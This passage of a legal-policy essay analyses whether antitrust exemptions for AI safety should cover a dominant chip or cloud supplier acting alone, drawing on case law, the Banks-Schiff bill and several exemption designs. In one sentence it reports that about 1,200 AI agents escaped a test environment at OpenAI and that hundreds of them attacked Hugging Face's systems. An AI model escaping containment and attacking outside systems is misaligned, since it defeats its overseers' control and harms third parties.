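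The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 protects firms acting alone, but only in insurance. Under the Act, federal antitrust law applies to "the business of insurance" only to the extent that states do not regulate it. Because the exemption covers an activity, an insurer acting alone can use it against a section 2 claim. Congress removed most health insurance from the exemption in 2021.

Congress also made an exception for any agreement to boycott, coerce or intimidate, and for any "act of boycott, coercion, or intimidation". The word "act" suggests that the exception can cover an insurer that pressures others while acting alone.

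The Supreme Court explained what counts as a boycott in *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), in which several states accused insurers and reinsurers of forcing changes to standard liability policies. Refusing to sell a policy except on certain terms is not a boycott, even if several insurers agree on those terms. It becomes a boycott when they also refuse unrelated business to force acceptance of the terms. If the same distinction applied to compute, a chip maker could withhold chips until the buyer accepted location checks on those chips, but not to change how the buyer used hardware from another supplier, such as AMD.

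### A cooperative with a monopoly

A firm that benefits from an exemption for joint action can still be liable for monopolization, as one dairy cooperative learned. The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922 allowed farmers to market their products jointly through cooperatives, which courts might otherwise have treated as price-fixing conspiracies. The dairy cooperative sold milk for about 2,000 farmers in Maryland and Virginia and supplied about 86% of the milk that dealers bought in the Washington, D.C., area.

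The government accused the cooperative of monopolization. It said the cooperative had tried to interfere with trucks carrying other farmers' milk, and had forced a dairy that owed it money to buy its milk. It also said the cooperative had organized a boycott of a farm-supply store because the store's owner had a dairy that bought milk elsewhere.

The cooperative had also bought Embassy Dairy, a large dealer that competed with the cooperative's customers and got its milk from independent farmers. Embassy's owners promised not to compete in the Washington area for ten years, and to try to persuade their former suppliers to join the cooperative or send their milk to Baltimore.

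The trial judge ruled that the Embassy purchase was unlawful but dismissed the monopolization claim, reasoning that the exemption covered everything the cooperative did by itself. In *Maryland and Virginia Milk Producers Association v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on Embassy and reinstated the monopolization claim. Congress had wanted farmers in a cooperative to have "the same unified competitive advantage—and responsibility" as businesspeople in a corporation. The farmers could agree on a price for their milk, but their cooperative had no more right than a corporation to suppress competition from outsiders.

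The cooperative also argued that Congress had given the Secretary of Agriculture the power to control cooperatives that raised prices too far. The Court held that this power supplemented the Sherman Act and did not replace it. A supplier would therefore probably lose an argument that a duty to notify an agency under an AI exemption had replaced section 2.

In *Milk Producers*, permission to cooperate did not include permission to exclude others. That distinction also answers the argument that if Congress lets ten competitors agree on a safety rule, one dominant supplier should be free to adopt the same rule alone. If Nvidia, AMD and Google wrote an exempt safety standard together, Nvidia could still face a section 2 claim for enforcing it only against developers that bought AMD's chips.

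An EU court reached a similar result in *Tetra Pak Rausing v Commission* (1990). Tetra Pak bought a company that held an exclusive patent licence for a new way of sterilizing milk cartons. The licence qualified for an exemption from the rule on agreements, but acquiring it delayed a competitor's entry into a market that Tetra Pak dominated. The court held that the exemption did not prevent a finding of abuse.

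### How courts read exemptions

The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that courts should read antitrust exemptions narrowly. In *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), Blue Shield of Texas had agreements with pharmacies that limited what its policyholders paid to $2 per prescription. Independent pharmacies sued, and Blue Shield relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act's exemption for the business of insurance. The Court ruled against Blue Shield 5–4 because buying drugs is not the business of insurance, even when an insurer does it.

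A court that read an AI exemption this way might protect an exchange of safety test results but not the supplier's later decision to cut off the developer.

The rule that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly may be weaker than it used to be. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for exemptions from overtime law, saying they deserve a fair reading. A supplier could ask for the same approach to antitrust exemptions, but the Court has not abandoned its narrow reading of them.

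Courts occasionally find that another federal law has displaced antitrust law even though Congress never wrote an exemption. The leading case, *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), also involved conditions on a scarce product. Investors alleged that investment banks sold sought-after shares in new companies only to buyers who promised to buy more shares later at higher prices, pay inflated commissions or take less attractive shares.

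The Supreme Court held that the investors could not sue under antitrust law. The Securities and Exchange Commission had authority over this conduct and used it. The conduct was central to the markets the agency regulated, and antitrust courts might have punished practices the agency wanted to permit.

A chip maker could make the same argument about export controls. BIS has authority over where advanced chips go and uses it actively, so the argument has some force when BIS forbids a sale. But BIS does not regulate how a chip maker chooses between lawful buyers. A supplier whose conditions go beyond the export rules can usually obey both those rules and antitrust law, so a court has no conflict to resolve. In *Otter Tail*, the Supreme Court likewise refused to find that federal regulation of electricity had displaced the Sherman Act.

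### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on July 23, 2026. The bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides.

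The sponsors mainly want to stop foreign competitors from copying American models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Google, which sells chips and cloud services as well as models, supports the bill.

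Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He said that members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation, but that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The article argues for the bill, and its authors developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors.

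The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains two exemptions. The information clause covers firms that exchange information or assistance about a covered AI security risk. The delay clause covers firms that agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI to reduce such risks, provided they first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction.

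The covered risks include theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. A firm claiming either exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of addressing a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes.

Both clauses protect "2 or more non-Federal entities", so a supplier that announces a policy and refuses buyers on its own gets no protection from them. But the entities need not be AI developers or competitors. A chip maker and its customer are two entities, and their supply contract is an agreement. A supplier might therefore have more protection if its buyers signed a safety term than if it acted alone, which reverses the usual advantage of acting alone under *Colgate*.

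### The missing limit on monopolization

Schiff's summary lists monopolization and boycotts among the things that would stay illegal, but the bill applies that limit only to the information clause. The sponsors may have left it out of the delay clause because an agreement to delay a model already resembles a restriction on output, and some of the listed prohibitions might have cancelled the exemption. That would explain leaving out the ban on dividing markets, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the ban on monopolization.

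The delay clause also does not require firms to restrict their own AI. Two cloud companies could agree to deny computing power to a third company's project, notify the Justice Department and claim the exemption without waiting for approval. Because the notice would be confidential, the third company might not learn of it until after suing.

A court could limit the damage by reading the exemption narrowly, and the firms would have to prove that safety was their only purpose. That would be difficult for a company that competes with the developer it cut off. Just Security argues that these safeguards make anticompetitive abuse highly unlikely. They seem strong against an obvious cartel, but weaker when a dominant supplier has sincere safety concerns and also benefits from excluding a rival. The exemption depends mostly on purpose, and a rule adopted for a good purpose can still exclude competitors.

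Earlier versions gave the government more control. Latta's June text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), also required notice to the FTC. The Congressional Record (2026) for July 13 contains a Senate version by Schiff and Banks. Under both versions, a firm would lose the exemption if the Attorney General determined that it was "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

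The bill introduced ten days later dropped that power. If firms proved good faith and an exclusive safety purpose, the Attorney General could get an injunction only by showing that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. Harm to competition would no longer be enough. The earlier delay clause covered exchanges of information or assistance about coordinated delays, and the later bill extended it to the agreements to delay.

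### The three examples under these proposals

Two other proposals would extend the 2015 cybersecurity law. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that section 1706 of the House's defence bill would keep the law in force through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The draft Great American AI Act would extend the law through the 2035 financial year, according to ArcaMax. The table treats both proposals together because an extension by itself would not protect a supplier acting alone.

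| Example | Longer cybersecurity law | Banks-Schiff information clause | Banks-Schiff delay clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** safety framework and location checks | Covers shared data about cyber threats, but not the condition | Could cover location data that reveal smuggling to China, but not a refusal to sell | Does not cover an announced policy, but might cover a signed limit on training |
| **B:** rivals hand over test results and risk suspension | Covers results only if they describe a cyber threat | Could cover the handover, but not monopolization | Might cover a contract that lets the provider halt a rival's model |
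| **C:** compulsory monitoring software | Covers shared threat data, but not the requirement to install the software | Could cover supplying the software, but probably not withholding chips from buyers that decline it | Probably does not apply, because monitoring alone does not limit AI |

In Example B, the cloud provider could receive a competitor's test results under the bill's information clause only if it used them for security and had reasonable internal controls on other uses. It would lose the exemption if its own model developers used the results to plan a product launch, which is an improvement on a contract with no such controls.

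If the provider then suspended the competing developer, it would rely on the delay clause, arguing that the developer had agreed in the contract to stop training whenever the provider objected to its results, and that the provider had notified the Justice Department. The developer would answer that it had accepted the term because it needed the computing power, and that the provider had decided on the suspension alone. A court that followed *Royal Drug* would probably be sympathetic to the developer, but the bill's wording does not settle the question.

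The bill defines "assistance" to include software and hardware, so the chip maker in example C could argue that its monitoring software helps buyers prevent theft. But the exemption covers providing assistance, and the plaintiff would complain that the chip maker withheld chips. The information clause's list of prohibited conduct does not include tying, so the chip maker might have a slightly better argument against a tying claim under section 1 than against a monopolization claim.

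### The bill's chances in Congress

The sponsors tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that legislation. But the Senate never debated its own version of the bill in the summer. A vote to begin debate failed on July 14, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 votes.

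Congress had not finished the defence bill at the start of December, and it was unclear whether the final text would include the AI exemption. The separate Banks-Schiff bill will expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The sponsors could then reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in November, which would put Schiff in the majority.

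### What antitrust officials have said

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow development and suggested that some coordination might need antitrust waivers. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

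Mondaq collects the views of four current and former officials:

- **Andrew Ferguson**, the FTC's chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies might use both to keep competitors out.
- **Stanley Woodward**, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation. He offered to meet any leading lab that had a specific concern.
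- **Lina Khan**, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC and a Democratic appointee, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and contain no exemption for AI.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that AI companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it.

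All four were talking about cooperation between AI companies. Kanter's advice that companies can act separately is sound for a developer that delays its own model, but it is less reassuring for a dominant supplier whose decision can stop other companies' work. Ferguson's concern about moats applies at least as strongly to such a supplier, since it already has market power to protect.

### Guidance from the agencies

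The officials seem to prefer guidance to new legislation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing genuine cybersecurity information. Woodward alluded to that statement as a possible model. Congress still passed the cybersecurity exemption the next year because some uncertainty remained.

The agencies are also considering replacements for their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, recommended in a comment that they restore a "safe harbor" for competitors with a combined market share of up to 20%. It also recommended a 25% limit for joint research and favourable treatment for safety standards open to everyone on equal terms.

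Those market-share limits would exclude any collaboration in AI chips that involved Nvidia, whose share is at least 66%. The guidelines would also concern agreements between competitors, so even a generous version would offer little guidance to a supplier that sets its own terms. Guidance also only describes when the agencies are likely to sue. A court may find it persuasive, but a developer or a state attorney general can still bring a claim.

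The Justice Department's business-review procedure is a better fit for one supplier. A company describes a proposed action, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge that action. A chip maker could submit its safety condition before adopting it, with the technical specification and the rules for refusing buyers. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat. The delay matters less for a standing condition of sale, which a supplier can plan in advance.

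## Whether a safety exemption should cover a dominant supplier acting alone

Full immunity for a dominant supplier that sets safety conditions alone would be hard to justify. US law already lets such a supplier refuse to sell to most customers, so an exemption would mainly affect sales with conditions attached, which are more likely than refusals to exclude its competitors. If Congress wants to protect those sales, a defence that plaintiffs can rebut would be safer than immunity.

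Hardly anyone has asked for a safety exemption that covers a dominant supplier acting alone. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not protect a chip maker that cuts off a customer. Most critics were responding to that request, so their arguments apply only partly to a supplier acting alone.

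The case for covering a dominant supplier acting alone has three premises. The supplier can influence developers who aren't bound by any agreement. It hesitates to do so because it fears antitrust damages, which US courts triple. An exemption would remove that fear while keeping the harm to competition acceptable.

### Developers that stay outside an agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom that makes AI more dangerous. A safety agreement slows only the developers that sign it, and a developer that doesn't sign can use the time to catch up. But that developer still needs chips, so a chip maker could impose a safety condition on it without its consent.

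A supplier's safety condition works only if the developer can't buy elsewhere. A chip maker with 15% of the market can set almost any condition without violating section 2, so it doesn't need an exemption, but a developer that dislikes the condition will switch to another supplier. An exemption would therefore matter mostly to suppliers with enough power to misuse it.

Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, sees a risk that monopolists in chips and cloud computing will use their power to dominate AI services. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* describes an industry with many new entrants, where lasting market power is rare. If that description is right about chips as well as AI models, an exemption would achieve very little, because suppliers would have little influence over developers and little risk of liability under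 section 2.

Suppliers also have the least influence over the largest developers, including OpenAI, which had the best-known accident of 2026. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in July about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused some of its training. A safety condition that Nvidia could enforce only against start-ups would not have prevented the accident, and Nvidia would have been reluctant to cut off OpenAI, in which it has invested heavily.

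### How much the fear of damages deters

Developers that act together have good reason to worry about lawsuits. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the complaint cites Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a court challenge but that the cost of defending it may deter companies.

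Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, calls overdeterrence the most serious policy risk in this area. He argues that mistaken enforcement is especially harmful in new technologies, because products and standards that companies abandon may never appear. He was writing about collaboration, but fear of mistaken enforcement might also lead a supplier acting alone to abandon a useful safety condition.

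A supplier that only refuses to sell faces much less legal risk, because under *Trinko* and *Novell* a refusal is usually lawful, especially if the buyer does not compete with the supplier. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made a similar point about developers. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended first. He was right that either company can delay its own model without an exemption. But he also suggested that the two could "agree not to build" superintelligence, and such an agreement could violate section 1.

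The fear of damages is more reasonable for conditional sales, which can be unlawful under *Lorain Journal* and the tying cases. In an invented example, a chip maker's verification rule would cost a competitor $200 million, and the chip maker thinks it has a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost $20 million to defend.

| | Damages tripled | Damages limited to actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damages | $30 million | $10 million |
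| Cost of defence | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total expected cost | $50 million | $30 million |

A chip maker that expected to earn $300 million by excluding the competitor would adopt the rule even if courts tripled the damages. One that expected to earn nothing from the rule might give it up even if they did not. The threat of damages can therefore discourage a sincere supplier more than a self-interested one, which is a good argument for some protection. But reducing damages has a limited effect, because most of the remaining cost in the table comes from defending the case.

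There is little evidence that antitrust risk has stopped suppliers from setting safety conditions. The companies that complained about that risk were mostly developers that wanted to cooperate. Nvidia had no exemption and was under Justice Department investigation when it required its Fleet Intelligence software abroad and reportedly limited cloud companies' Chinese business. But those terms supported US export policy, so Nvidia could expect some sympathy from the government. Its lawyers might worry more about a condition aimed at catastrophic AI risk.

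### What a US exemption would leave in place

An American statute would not protect a supplier from Article 102. In *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice explained that national law excuses anticompetitive conduct only if that law leaves a company no choice. That case concerned French law, but a US statute that merely permitted a safety condition would presumably help even less. If Nvidia's revenue stayed at its latest quarterly level of $115.8 billion for a year, the maximum fine, 10% of worldwide turnover, would be about $46 billion, although actual fines have been far smaller.

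A chip maker that sells worldwide would therefore still need to justify its condition in Europe or use different terms there. This weakens the case for broad immunity, because the chip maker would have to design a proportionate rule anyway.

State law could also create liability. On January 1, 2027, California's main antitrust statute will begin to cover monopolization by a single firm. Only the state's attorney general and district attorneys can enforce that part of the law, and they must prove "substantial market power", which the statute does not define, according to National Law Review's *California’s Monopolization Act Passes Go* (2026). Legislators dropped a proposal to reject the federal limits on refusal-to-deal claims, but the state's standards may still be less demanding than section 2's, according to WilmerHale's *A New Source Of Antitrust Exposure* (2026). Most state antitrust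 laws already apply to single firms, as Hovenkamp's *What is in California’s “Compete Act”?* (2026) points out.

Congress could write the exemption to cover claims under state antitrust laws as well as federal ones, as it did with the protections for joint research in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. But the exemption would be harder to pass if it stopped California from enforcing its new statute against companies based there.

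How much an exemption would harm competition depends partly on who can still sue. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to break up Google's advertising-technology business and instead ordered Google to change its conduct. Legal 500 reports that she counted pending private lawsuits as an extra incentive for Google to comply. If Congress barred private claims over safety conditions, that incentive would disappear, and agencies with limited staff would have to detect every abuse themselves.

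### The symmetry argument

If Congress exempted safety rules that several companies adopt together but not the same rules adopted by one company alone, a chip maker's lawyers would advise it to find a partner. This would be perverse, because antitrust law generally treats agreements between companies as more dangerous than one company acting alone. Companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices and launch dates.

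Joint action can also leave a developer with fewer alternatives. Nvidia supplies about 66% of the computing power shipped by the five large chip designers, so a developer it rejects can still approach the companies that supply the other 34%. If all five agreed to reject the developer, it would have almost no other suppliers to approach.

But the symmetry argument is weaker for refusals to sell, where an exemption for joint action would mostly give groups a freedom that single firms already have. Without an exemption, developers that agree to pause risk per se condemnation, whereas a supplier that refuses to sell on its own usually wins in court. The remaining asymmetry concerns conditional sales by a dominant supplier.

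Defenders of an exemption limited to joint action can also argue that a group faces checks that a lone monopolist does not. AMD and Google would probably object to a security standard that only Nvidia's chips could meet, and an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act needs the Attorney General's approval and close government supervision.

This reply works for section 708 but less well for the Banks-Schiff bill, whose delay clause requires companies to notify the Justice Department but not to wait for permission. Group members may also share an interest in holding back a company that was not invited, so their disagreements protect members better than they protect outsiders.

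Extending immunity to single firms would remove the incentive to find a partner, but Congress could address that incentive more narrowly. It could provide that a supplier and its customer do not count as the two required entities when the supplier wrote the safety term and the customer had to accept it to get compute. This would stop a dominant supplier from gaining immunity by putting its own policy into a contract. If Congress also wanted to protect suppliers acting alone, it could require them to meet the same public standard and accept the same outside supervision as groups.

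### Who would make the rules

A supplier with an exemption would make rules for an industry that did not choose it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition between AI companies is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself when the company calling for restraint is winning. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly said that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

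Both were writing about developers, but the objection applies at least as strongly to a chip maker. A developer can usually appeal a public regulator's decision, and voters can replace the politicians who appointed the regulator, but a developer that a chip maker turns away may not even learn why. Suppliers already make rules through their contracts, and an exemption would remove one of the few ways an outsider can challenge how they use that power.

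Smaller AI companies mainly worry about falling permanently behind. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a research organisation backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He says a freeze would let whoever leads today dominate the market. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) also quotes another Cohere co-founder, Nick Frosst, who thinks a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, money and customers. Perplexity, an AI company, is sceptical of any company that asks for regulation protecting its own market position.

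These companies would benefit from fewer rules, so they are not neutral either. A safety condition on chips is also less drastic than a freeze, because a developer that meets it can keep growing. But a fixed compliance cost would burden a small company more. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner appointed by President Biden, told NPR that companies locked out by powerful incumbents can only sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

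Opposition to an exemption comes from both left and right. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), written from an anti-monopoly position, calls the industry's request "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new safety rules would burden start-ups and strengthen companies like Anthropic. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* goes further and suggests preventing chip designers from investing in AI developers. That would remove a chip designer's financial reason to favour one customer over another, which conduct rules cannot fully do. It would also cut off a large source of funding for developers, including some that compete with Google.

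### Regulating developers directly

Restraining developers that refuse to join an agreement does not require a chip maker's help, because a law can do it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that safety can depend on whether developers are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and proposes legislation that would require them to do so. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises the proposal's main rules, including independent safety tests and government power to block unsafe models. It also describes a stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

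*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* concludes that rules set in advance are likely to work better in this industry than antitrust enforcement after the fact. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also preferred regulation in advance, and opposed an exemption. Such regulation would bind large and small developers whichever chips they used, and suppliers would not have to judge their customers.

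It would also greatly weaken the first premise, since the government could then act against developers outside an agreement. But Congress has not passed such a law, and President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Supporters of supplier conditions can reasonably answer that an imperfect private rule is better than none. This is a good argument for letting suppliers try such conditions, but a weaker one for immunity, because Congress would have to pass an exemption too. If Congress can pass only one short bill, protecting chip makers from lawsuits would not obviously do more for safety than requiring developers to test their models.

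### Five possible designs

Congress and the agencies have several options between doing nothing and granting full immunity.

| Design | Who bears the burden of proof | What a private plaintiff can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No coverage | The plaintiff proves monopoly power and harm, then the supplier offers a justification | Seek triple damages and a court order |
| Agency guidance or a business-review letter | The same as with no coverage | Seek triple damages and a court order |
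| Rebuttable defence | The supplier proves that it followed the required safeguards, then the plaintiff must rebut the defence | Seek damages and a court order if the rebuttal succeeds |
| Damages limited to actual loss | The same as with no coverage | Recover its loss once and seek a court order |
| Full immunity | The supplier proves that the statute covers its conduct | Argue that the statute does not apply, or ask an agency to act if the statute allows it |

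**No coverage** is a reasonable choice for refusals, and it keeps pressure on a supplier to choose a narrow rule. But courts would probably refuse to count preventing a catastrophe as a benefit, so a well-designed condition could still be unlawful if it harmed competition.

The Chamber's experts mostly opposed an exemption, and guidance was their most popular choice. One preferred it partly because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another wanted the agencies to answer requests for review letters promptly. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

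Neither guidance nor a review letter would stop an excluded competitor from suing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that agencies cannot create a new exemption by reinterpreting an old one.

**Limiting damages to actual loss** would be a modest change with a precedent in the research act. An injured competitor would still be compensated and could still get the condition removed. But damages are tripled partly because many violations go undetected. If plaintiffs discover and prove only a third of violations, a supplier liable only for actual loss would pay, on average, for a third of the harm it causes. The limit is easier to defend when the condition is published, because competitors can find out about it and sue.

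Full immunity would give a supplier the most certainty but would protect competitors least. Felstead reproduces a 2025 draft from the Law Reform Institute that comes close to full immunity, exempting anyone who provides or exchanges information or assistance to reduce the risks of advanced AI models. The draft doesn't require two companies to take part, so a chip maker acting alone could have argued that its monitoring software was "assistance". The institute also proposed letting the Justice Department and the FTC seek injunctions. That would be a useful safeguard, but a start-up would have to persuade an agency to take its case and might run out of money before the agency acted.

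**A rebuttable defence** would treat protecting the public as a legitimate aim if a supplier follows safeguards specified by statute. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide when safety should outweigh competition, and Congress could do so by enacting this defence. A judge would then check whether the supplier had followed the safeguards, instead of guessing whether its rule cut the risk of a catastrophe by one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. The other designs either do not address the difficulty of estimating that reduction or handle it badly.

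Once the supplier had proved this, the court would presume the condition was lawful. The plaintiff could rebut the presumption by showing either that safety was a pretext, or that the condition shut out competition and a less restrictive rule would have worked nearly as well. The second option matters because a supplier can sincerely want safety and still choose a rule that excludes its competitors.

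ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* quotes *du Pont v. FTC* (1984), which offers a possible model for the first route. In that case, an appeals court held that the FTC could not treat certain practices by a single firm as unfair without some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate business reason. That test could help a court identify a pretext, but not a sincere rule that was broader than necessary.

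Congress could combine this defence with limited damages. A supplier that followed the safeguards in good faith but chose too broad a rule would pay only the plaintiff's actual loss, but would pay triple that amount if its safety reason was a pretext. To reduce the cost of defending a good rule, a judge could decide first whether the supplier had met the safeguards, after a limited exchange of documents. That decision would not always be quick, because a jury may have to decide whether a supplier's approval process is genuine, as in the surgical-robot case.

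### Safeguards and the exclusion they prevent

| Safeguard | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The condition applies a public standard or one from an impartial body | A technical test that only the supplier's own product passes |
| The supplier publishes its criteria and any exceptions | Refusals for secret or changing reasons |
| The supplier's own business and affiliates face the same test | Leniency towards a developer in which the supplier has an interest |
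| An outside assessor decides who passes | A supplier failing a competitor on its own judgement |
| A confidentiality wall protects test results | The supplier's staff using a competitor's results commercially |
| Buyers can appeal and get a quick decision | Slow approval that delays a competitor |
| The condition expires unless the supplier justifies renewing it | A rule that outlasts its reason |

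A safeguard requiring equal treatment of affiliates means little if the law counts only companies that the supplier controls as affiliates. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and will receive a share of its revenue until 2030. This may not amount to control, but it gives Microsoft a large interest in OpenAI's success. Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's data centres is not a shareholding. The definition of an affiliate should therefore include any company in which the supplier holds a significant stake, whose revenue it shares, or for which it has provided a large financial guarantee.

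An outside assessor also needs to be independent of the company that pays it. The American Conservative says Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also objects that one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leadership, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A developer that failed a test would cite these facts in court, even though they don't show that either assessor is biased. Congress could let a public agency license assessors and assign them to cases, with suppliers paying into a common fund. InfoCom reports that Amodei's proposed law would also rely on government agencies or licensed outsiders for mandatory tests.

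Confidentiality is harder. ITIF wants the agencies to restore an old safe harbour for information exchanges. The safe harbour required that a third party collect the data and that the data be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. These conditions suit industry statistics but not a safety check on a model due for release next week. Abbott's suggestions of independent administrators, clean rooms and access controls fit better. The assessor could examine the model in a secure environment and tell the supplier only whether it had passed.

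Felstead would allow agreed pauses only through a transparent, reviewable process with a time limit and narrowly defined safety triggers. A supplier's condition could have similar limits. For example, it might last two years and be renewed only if evidence showed that the danger remained and that no less restrictive rule had become available. This time limit would also prevent a chip maker from using *Jerrold* to defend a launch-period restriction indefinitely.

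None of the safeguards in the table removes the fixed cost of compliance. A $20 million testing programme can drive out a small developer even if the standard is public and the assessor is fair. The statute should also require suppliers to accept equivalent audits that a developer has already passed, and to exempt small orders unless the risk justifies including them. Some dangerous models may need relatively little compute, so exempting small orders could weaken the safety benefit.

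### The three examples under a rebuttable defence

**Example A.** The chip maker accepts large orders only from buyers that have published a safety framework and allow location verification. It could base the first requirement on a public code such as the EU's, and accept equivalent frameworks. It would publish what location data it collects and how quickly it decides on orders. An independent assessor would check frameworks and location reports, applying the same test to any developer in which the chip maker had an interest. With those changes, the chip maker would probably qualify for the defence, although it would seldom need it because turning away buyers that don't meet its conditions rarely harms competition among chip makers.

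If the chip maker required every AI chip on the site to use the chip maker's own signature format, it would fail the first safeguard. It could regain the defence by adopting an open format that AMD and Google could also use. If AMD showed that the chip maker had delayed publishing the format until its own next generation of chips was ready, the delay would be strong evidence of pretext.

In Example B, the cloud provider demands competing developers' test results and may suspend a developer whose results it objects to. This arrangement meets almost none of the safeguards, because the provider judges its competitors by its own standards and sees their confidential results. To use the defence, the provider would have to give the decision to an outside assessor, put its own models through the same test and let developers appeal before a suspension took effect. It could still suspend a developer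 immediately to stop an attack on its servers, if it restored service once the danger had passed.

Under these terms a provider would no longer see its competitors' results, so one that mainly wanted to learn about them would have little reason to accept, while one worried about safety would lose much less. The defence would therefore distinguish between the two better than a test based only on stated purpose. A developer could still rebut the defence with evidence of how the system worked in practice, for example that the provider's own models passed in three days while competitors waited 30.

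**Example C.** The chip maker requires every buyer to run its own monitoring software. The chip maker would not qualify if equally good tools were available, because a public specification would protect the chips without excluding other software companies. It could qualify temporarily if no standard existed and only its engineers understood the new chips. During that time, it should help an impartial body write a specification, keep the monitoring data away from its sales staff and let an outside laboratory compare rival tools with its own. Once another tool passed, the chip maker would have to accept it or lose the defence.
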